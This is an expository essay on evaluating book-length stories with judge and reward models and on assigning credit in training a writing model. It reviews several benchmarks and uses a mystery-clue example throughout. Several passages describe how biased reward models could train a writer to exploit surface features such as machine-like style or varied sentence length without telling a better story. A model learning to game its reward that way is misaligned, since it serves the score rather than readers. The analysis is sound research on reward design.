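*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compares ways of having a model rate a whole book. Its dataset, LongStoryEval, covers 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025. The novels average 121,000 tokens, and the longest has 397,000. The dataset includes each book's average Goodreads rating and 340,000 reader reviews.

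Readers' ratings needed some repair first. People with moderate opinions are less likely to write reviews, so Yang and Jin discarded reviews until the remaining ones matched each book's full distribution of ratings. They also adjusted for strict and generous readers by rescaling each score $S$:

$$S' = \frac{S - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}\,\sigma_{\text{plat}} + \mu_{\text{plat}}.$$

Here $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reader's ratings, and $\mu_{\text{plat}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{plat}}$ are those of the whole platform. If the platform's mean is 3.9 and its standard deviation is 0.8, a 4 from a reader whose ratings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 becomes 4.7. A trainer who pays a few people to rate novels would need a similar adjustment, and would also have to count readers who stopped before the end, because otherwise the ratings would come only from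 those who liked the book enough to finish it.

Yang and Jin tested three procedures:

| Procedure | What the judge model reads | How it scores the book |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregation | Each chapter, with a plot summary of the earlier ones | Averages the chapter scores |
| Incremental updating | Each chapter, with a summary and its own previous review and scores | Revises its opinion after every chapter |
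| Summary-based | A plot summary, an analysis of the characters and some excerpts | Judges the book once |

Aggregation and summaries agreed better with readers than incremental updating did. But incremental updating is the most convenient of the three for credit assignment, because the change in its running score after each chapter could serve as that chapter's share of the rating, and no later chapter could alter that share.

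Aggregation assessed details better, while summaries required less computation. Yang and Jin found it most cost-efficient to write one concise summary and average several judgements of it. Commercial models' scores varied noticeably between runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. They say that scores vary less for short stories.

They also trained their own judge, NovelCritique, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 176,000 reviews of 450 of the books. It reads a book's summary, critiques each aspect and then gives an overall score. On the other 150 books, its scores agreed with readers' average ratings better than the scores from GPT-4o and the other models tested did.

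*ChangJuan* (Yang, Wang and Jin, 2026), a later benchmark of 300 Chinese novels, measures how well a judge model agrees with readers using Kendall's tau, which is the share of book pairs that the judge and readers order the same way minus the share they order differently. Training an 8-billion-parameter judge raised tau from 0.248 to 0.341. Ignoring ties, the trained judge orders about 67% of pairs as readers do, compared with 50% for guessing.

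The table converts these figures into books, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution and that all the disagreement is random noise.

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Books needed for the clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 1 | 100% | 178 |
| Noise as large as the real variation | 0.5 | 75% | 356 |
| Trained judge in *ChangJuan* | 0.341 | 67% | about 680 |
| The same model before training | 0.248 | 62% | about 1,230 |

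Whole-book training might need more books, because these judges compared published novels by different authors, which may differ more than the drafts one model writes from one premise. Some of the judges' disagreement is surely bias, which more books wouldn't remove.

### How a summary can hide the clue

A judge that reads a summary can agree fairly well with readers and still miss the muddy glove in chapter 2. In Yang and Jin's procedure, a model updates the summary after each chapter, so it includes or omits the glove before it processes chapter 29.

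If the summary never mentions the glove in chapter 2, books with and without the clue look the same to the judge. The ratings then depend on what the judge assumes when the glove turns up in the solution:

| What the judge reads or assumes | Clue and solution | Solution only | Clue's credit | Solution's credit in a book with the clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the full text correctly | 8 | 5 | $3q$ | +2 |
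| Assumes the glove is new | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Assumes an earlier chapter introduced it | 8 | 8 | 0 | +2 |

As before, $q$ is the chance that chapter 29 builds the solution on the clue. The last column compares including the solution with leaving it out. Either assumption reduces the clue's credit to zero, however many books the trainer rates. The suspicious judge also trains the model to stop using clues, and the generous one trains it to let a detective produce evidence that no earlier chapter introduced.

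A summary may omit some clues. If it includes the glove with probability $s$, and the judge assumes the glove is new when the summary omits it, the clue's credit is $3qs$. At $s = 0.5$ the credit halves and the required number of books quadruples, from 178 to about 711. The solution's credit becomes $3s - 1$, which is negative if summaries include the clue less than a third of the time.

Averaging chapter scores causes a different loss, because it gives a mystery's ending only one thirtieth of the weight, and readers give it more attention than that. If a well-prepared solution raises chapter 29's score from 6 to 8 and the other 29 scores stay the same, the book's average rises by only 0.067. Even an increase from 1 to 10 would raise it by only 0.3. Averaging also reduces noise, but not by enough to compensate. If each chapter's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, detecting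 the improvement takes 120 books, compared with four for a whole-book rating that rises by the full 2 points.

### Finding contradictions in a long story

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* reports two tests of how well a judge model reads long text. Both concern contradictions, which are easier to define than quality.

In the first, a judge listed the contradictions in complete stories that an earlier version of NSTAgent had written for 20 prompts. It reported an average of 3.7 in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000, so the count grew only 2.5 times while the length grew five times. The researchers conclude that a judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text, so they changed the main evaluation to have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words.

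The second test checked whether this restricted judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, forgets the beginning of a long story. The researchers inserted 120 pairs of plainly contradictory statements into stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The second statement was always in the final section, and the first was up to 101,000 words earlier. The judge found all 120 contradictions and put 119 in the right category. The distance between the statements made no detectable difference. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% of the contradictions in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones.

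The two results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. A judge may recognise a conspicuous contradiction across 100,000 words and still stop listing errors long before it has found them all. The number of errors in the first test was also unknown, so the longer stories may really have had fewer per page. The second test used explicit statements, and according to the paper, its results don't cover subtle contradictions that arise naturally. A missing clue is even subtler because there is no false sentence to quote.

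Repairing a book gets less credit when the judge's list of contradictions is incomplete. At the rate reported for 20,000-word stories, 100,000-word stories should have about nine more contradictions than 50,000-word stories, but the judge reported only 2.5 more. If the gap arose because the judge missed contradictions, not because the longer stories had fewer per word, then repairing one contradiction in a long novel lowers the reported count by only about a quarter of a contradiction on average.

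The judge also often raised false alarms. The researchers inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements as controls, and the judge reported a contradiction of the targeted type in 25% of them. It reported some kind of error in 79%, mostly a shift in style that the inserted text had caused. False alarms triggered by style shifts are a bias rather than random noise, so a model trained on the judge's ratings might learn never to interrupt its narration with a letter or a diary entry.

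A muddy glove that chapter 29 never uses could count as an abandoned plot element, which is one of the error types. The mystery's readers rate the book 6 with or without an unused glove. If a judge deducted half a point for it, the clue's credit would be $3q - 0.5(1-q)$. At $q = 0.1$ that is −0.15 instead of +0.3, so training would discourage clues before the model had learned to use them.

### Reward models that prefer machine-written stories

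*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models choose the stories that people prefer. Each of its 1,133 test cases has one preferred story and three rejected ones for the same premise. The stories average about 3,000 words. The best existing model, GPT-4o, chose the preferred story in 66.3% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

Three of the eight dedicated reward models scored between 15% and 21%. Random noise can pull a judge's accuracy down towards 25% but can't explain scores this far below that, so these models must have systematically favoured something in the rejected stories.

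One likely cause is a bias toward machine-written stories. Existing reward models did significantly worse on the 509 cases in which a human wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the three rejected ones. Xia and colleagues also checked a separate judging method, which chose correctly in 94% of the cases with only machine-written stories and 54% of those with a human story.

The labels may exaggerate the gap somewhat. For those cases, the researchers assumed the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped 91 of the original 600 cases where the annotators were unsure. People who know the expected answer may agree with it too readily.

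Credit assignment would efficiently pass such a bias on to the model. Suppose a judge gives half a point too much to novels in a smooth, machine-like style that readers don't value. By the earlier formula, that half point reaches two standard errors after 64 books, while the effect of the clue takes 178. The model also has far more opportunities to learn the style, because it appears on every page and the clue appears only once.

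Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% before training. Their first attempt used original human stories as the preferred examples and scored below 30%, perhaps because the model learned to recognise superficial signs of human writing. They replaced these with machine-written stories that drew on a human original, which made the two stories in each pair harder to tell apart by style.

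Even the successful version seems biased toward varied sentence length. The stories it chose varied more extremely in sentence length than the stories people preferred, and this was slightly more pronounced when it chose wrongly. Xia and colleagues suggest that it may treat such variation, which is typical of human prose, as a sign of quality. A writing model trained on this reward could learn to alternate very long and very short sentences without telling a better story.

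### A writer trained with a judge that is right 68% of the time

Training with an imperfect reward model can still improve a model's writing. The reward model in *Rewarding Creativity*, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, writes an analysis of two story continuations before choosing between them. On 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, its choices matched theirs 68.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 62.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%. A conventional reward model of the same size, which outputs only a score, reached 54.1%.

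If the errors are random, the conventional model, which is right 54.1% of the time, would need about 20 times as many comparisons as the model that is right 68.3% of the time to give an equally reliable average. The average verdict is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is 8.2 points for the conventional model and 36.6 for the other. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of that average.

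The researchers used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model that had already read 30 billion tokens of story-related text. For each prompt, GRPO sampled a group of continuations and picked one at random as a reference. Each of the others received +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if it didn't. Annotators then compared the trained model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts:

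| Trained writer compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO with the conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second row changes both the judge and the training method. When only the judge changed, annotators still preferred the writer trained with the better judge, with a win rate of 62.7%. This is good evidence that a more accurate judge leads to better stories, at least at this length. The published excerpts in the writer's training data had at most 2,000 characters, less than half a chapter of the mystery, so judging passages of that length never requires using a clue from 130,000 tokens earlier.

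The training method also multiplied each +1 or −1 by a weight that depended on how uncertain the model was while writing. Winning continuations earned +1.5 if the model had been uncertain and +0.5 if it had been confident. Losing ones received −1 and −1.5, respectively. The model therefore got a higher reward for being uncertain, whether the judge liked the story or not. This distortion may have been worth it, since annotators preferred the result to that of equal weights, with a win rate of 58.9%, but it still added a bias to the judge's own.

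### Several scores or written reasons

A single number leaves out much of what readers know about a book. Two novels may both average 6, one because every reader gave it a 6 and the other because half gave it an 8 and half a 4. The number also doesn't distinguish a good plot in dull prose from a weak plot in lively prose.

Separate scores would help with the second problem. Yang and Jin grouped the comments in their reviews under eight headings, including plot, characters, writing and emotional impact. Suppose plot accounts for 0.3 of the ratings' total variance of 1 and is independent of the other causes, and the clue affects only the plot. A separate plot score would then show the clue's value after 53 books instead of 178, because differences in prose would no longer obscure it.

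In practice the saving would probably be smaller. A reader who loved the ending may give every aspect of the book high marks, so the scores would be correlated. Reliable plot scores are also hard to get. The Goodreads reviews have only overall ratings, so NovelCritique has to derive its plot score from its own written critique. The trainer must then decide how much each score counts, and those weights define the goal just as a shaping reward does. Even a perfect plot score would be one number for all 30 chapters, so it would not show which chapters raised or lowered it.

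A written review could help a trainer find which choices affected the rating. For example, "The glove in chapter 29 came out of nowhere" suggests a problem with the link between that chapter and an earlier one. The trainer can then test the glove alone, which avoids the false positives that come from searching through 1,000 choices.

But reviews have gaps too. A reader who forgot the glove can't explain that it made the ending work. And when a book has neither the clue nor the solution, readers are unlikely to complain that a glove was missing. Readers can also be wrong about why they liked a book, and the reasons a judge model gives may not be what determined its score.

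In *Rewarding Creativity*, the written analysis seems to make the judge more accurate, but the writer receives only the +1 or −1, spread over the whole continuation. The paper therefore doesn't test whether reasons help identify which passages deserve credit.

Turning the reasons directly into rewards, by deducting points from each chapter a reviewer criticises, would be risky. A new ending could then change the reward for chapter 2, which is how training came to favour the worse of endings A and B. It is safer to use the review to decide where to branch, such as at the glove in chapter 2. A wrong explanation from the reviewer would then only waste the extra books, without changing the goal. The judge's bias would still affect the ratings of those books.
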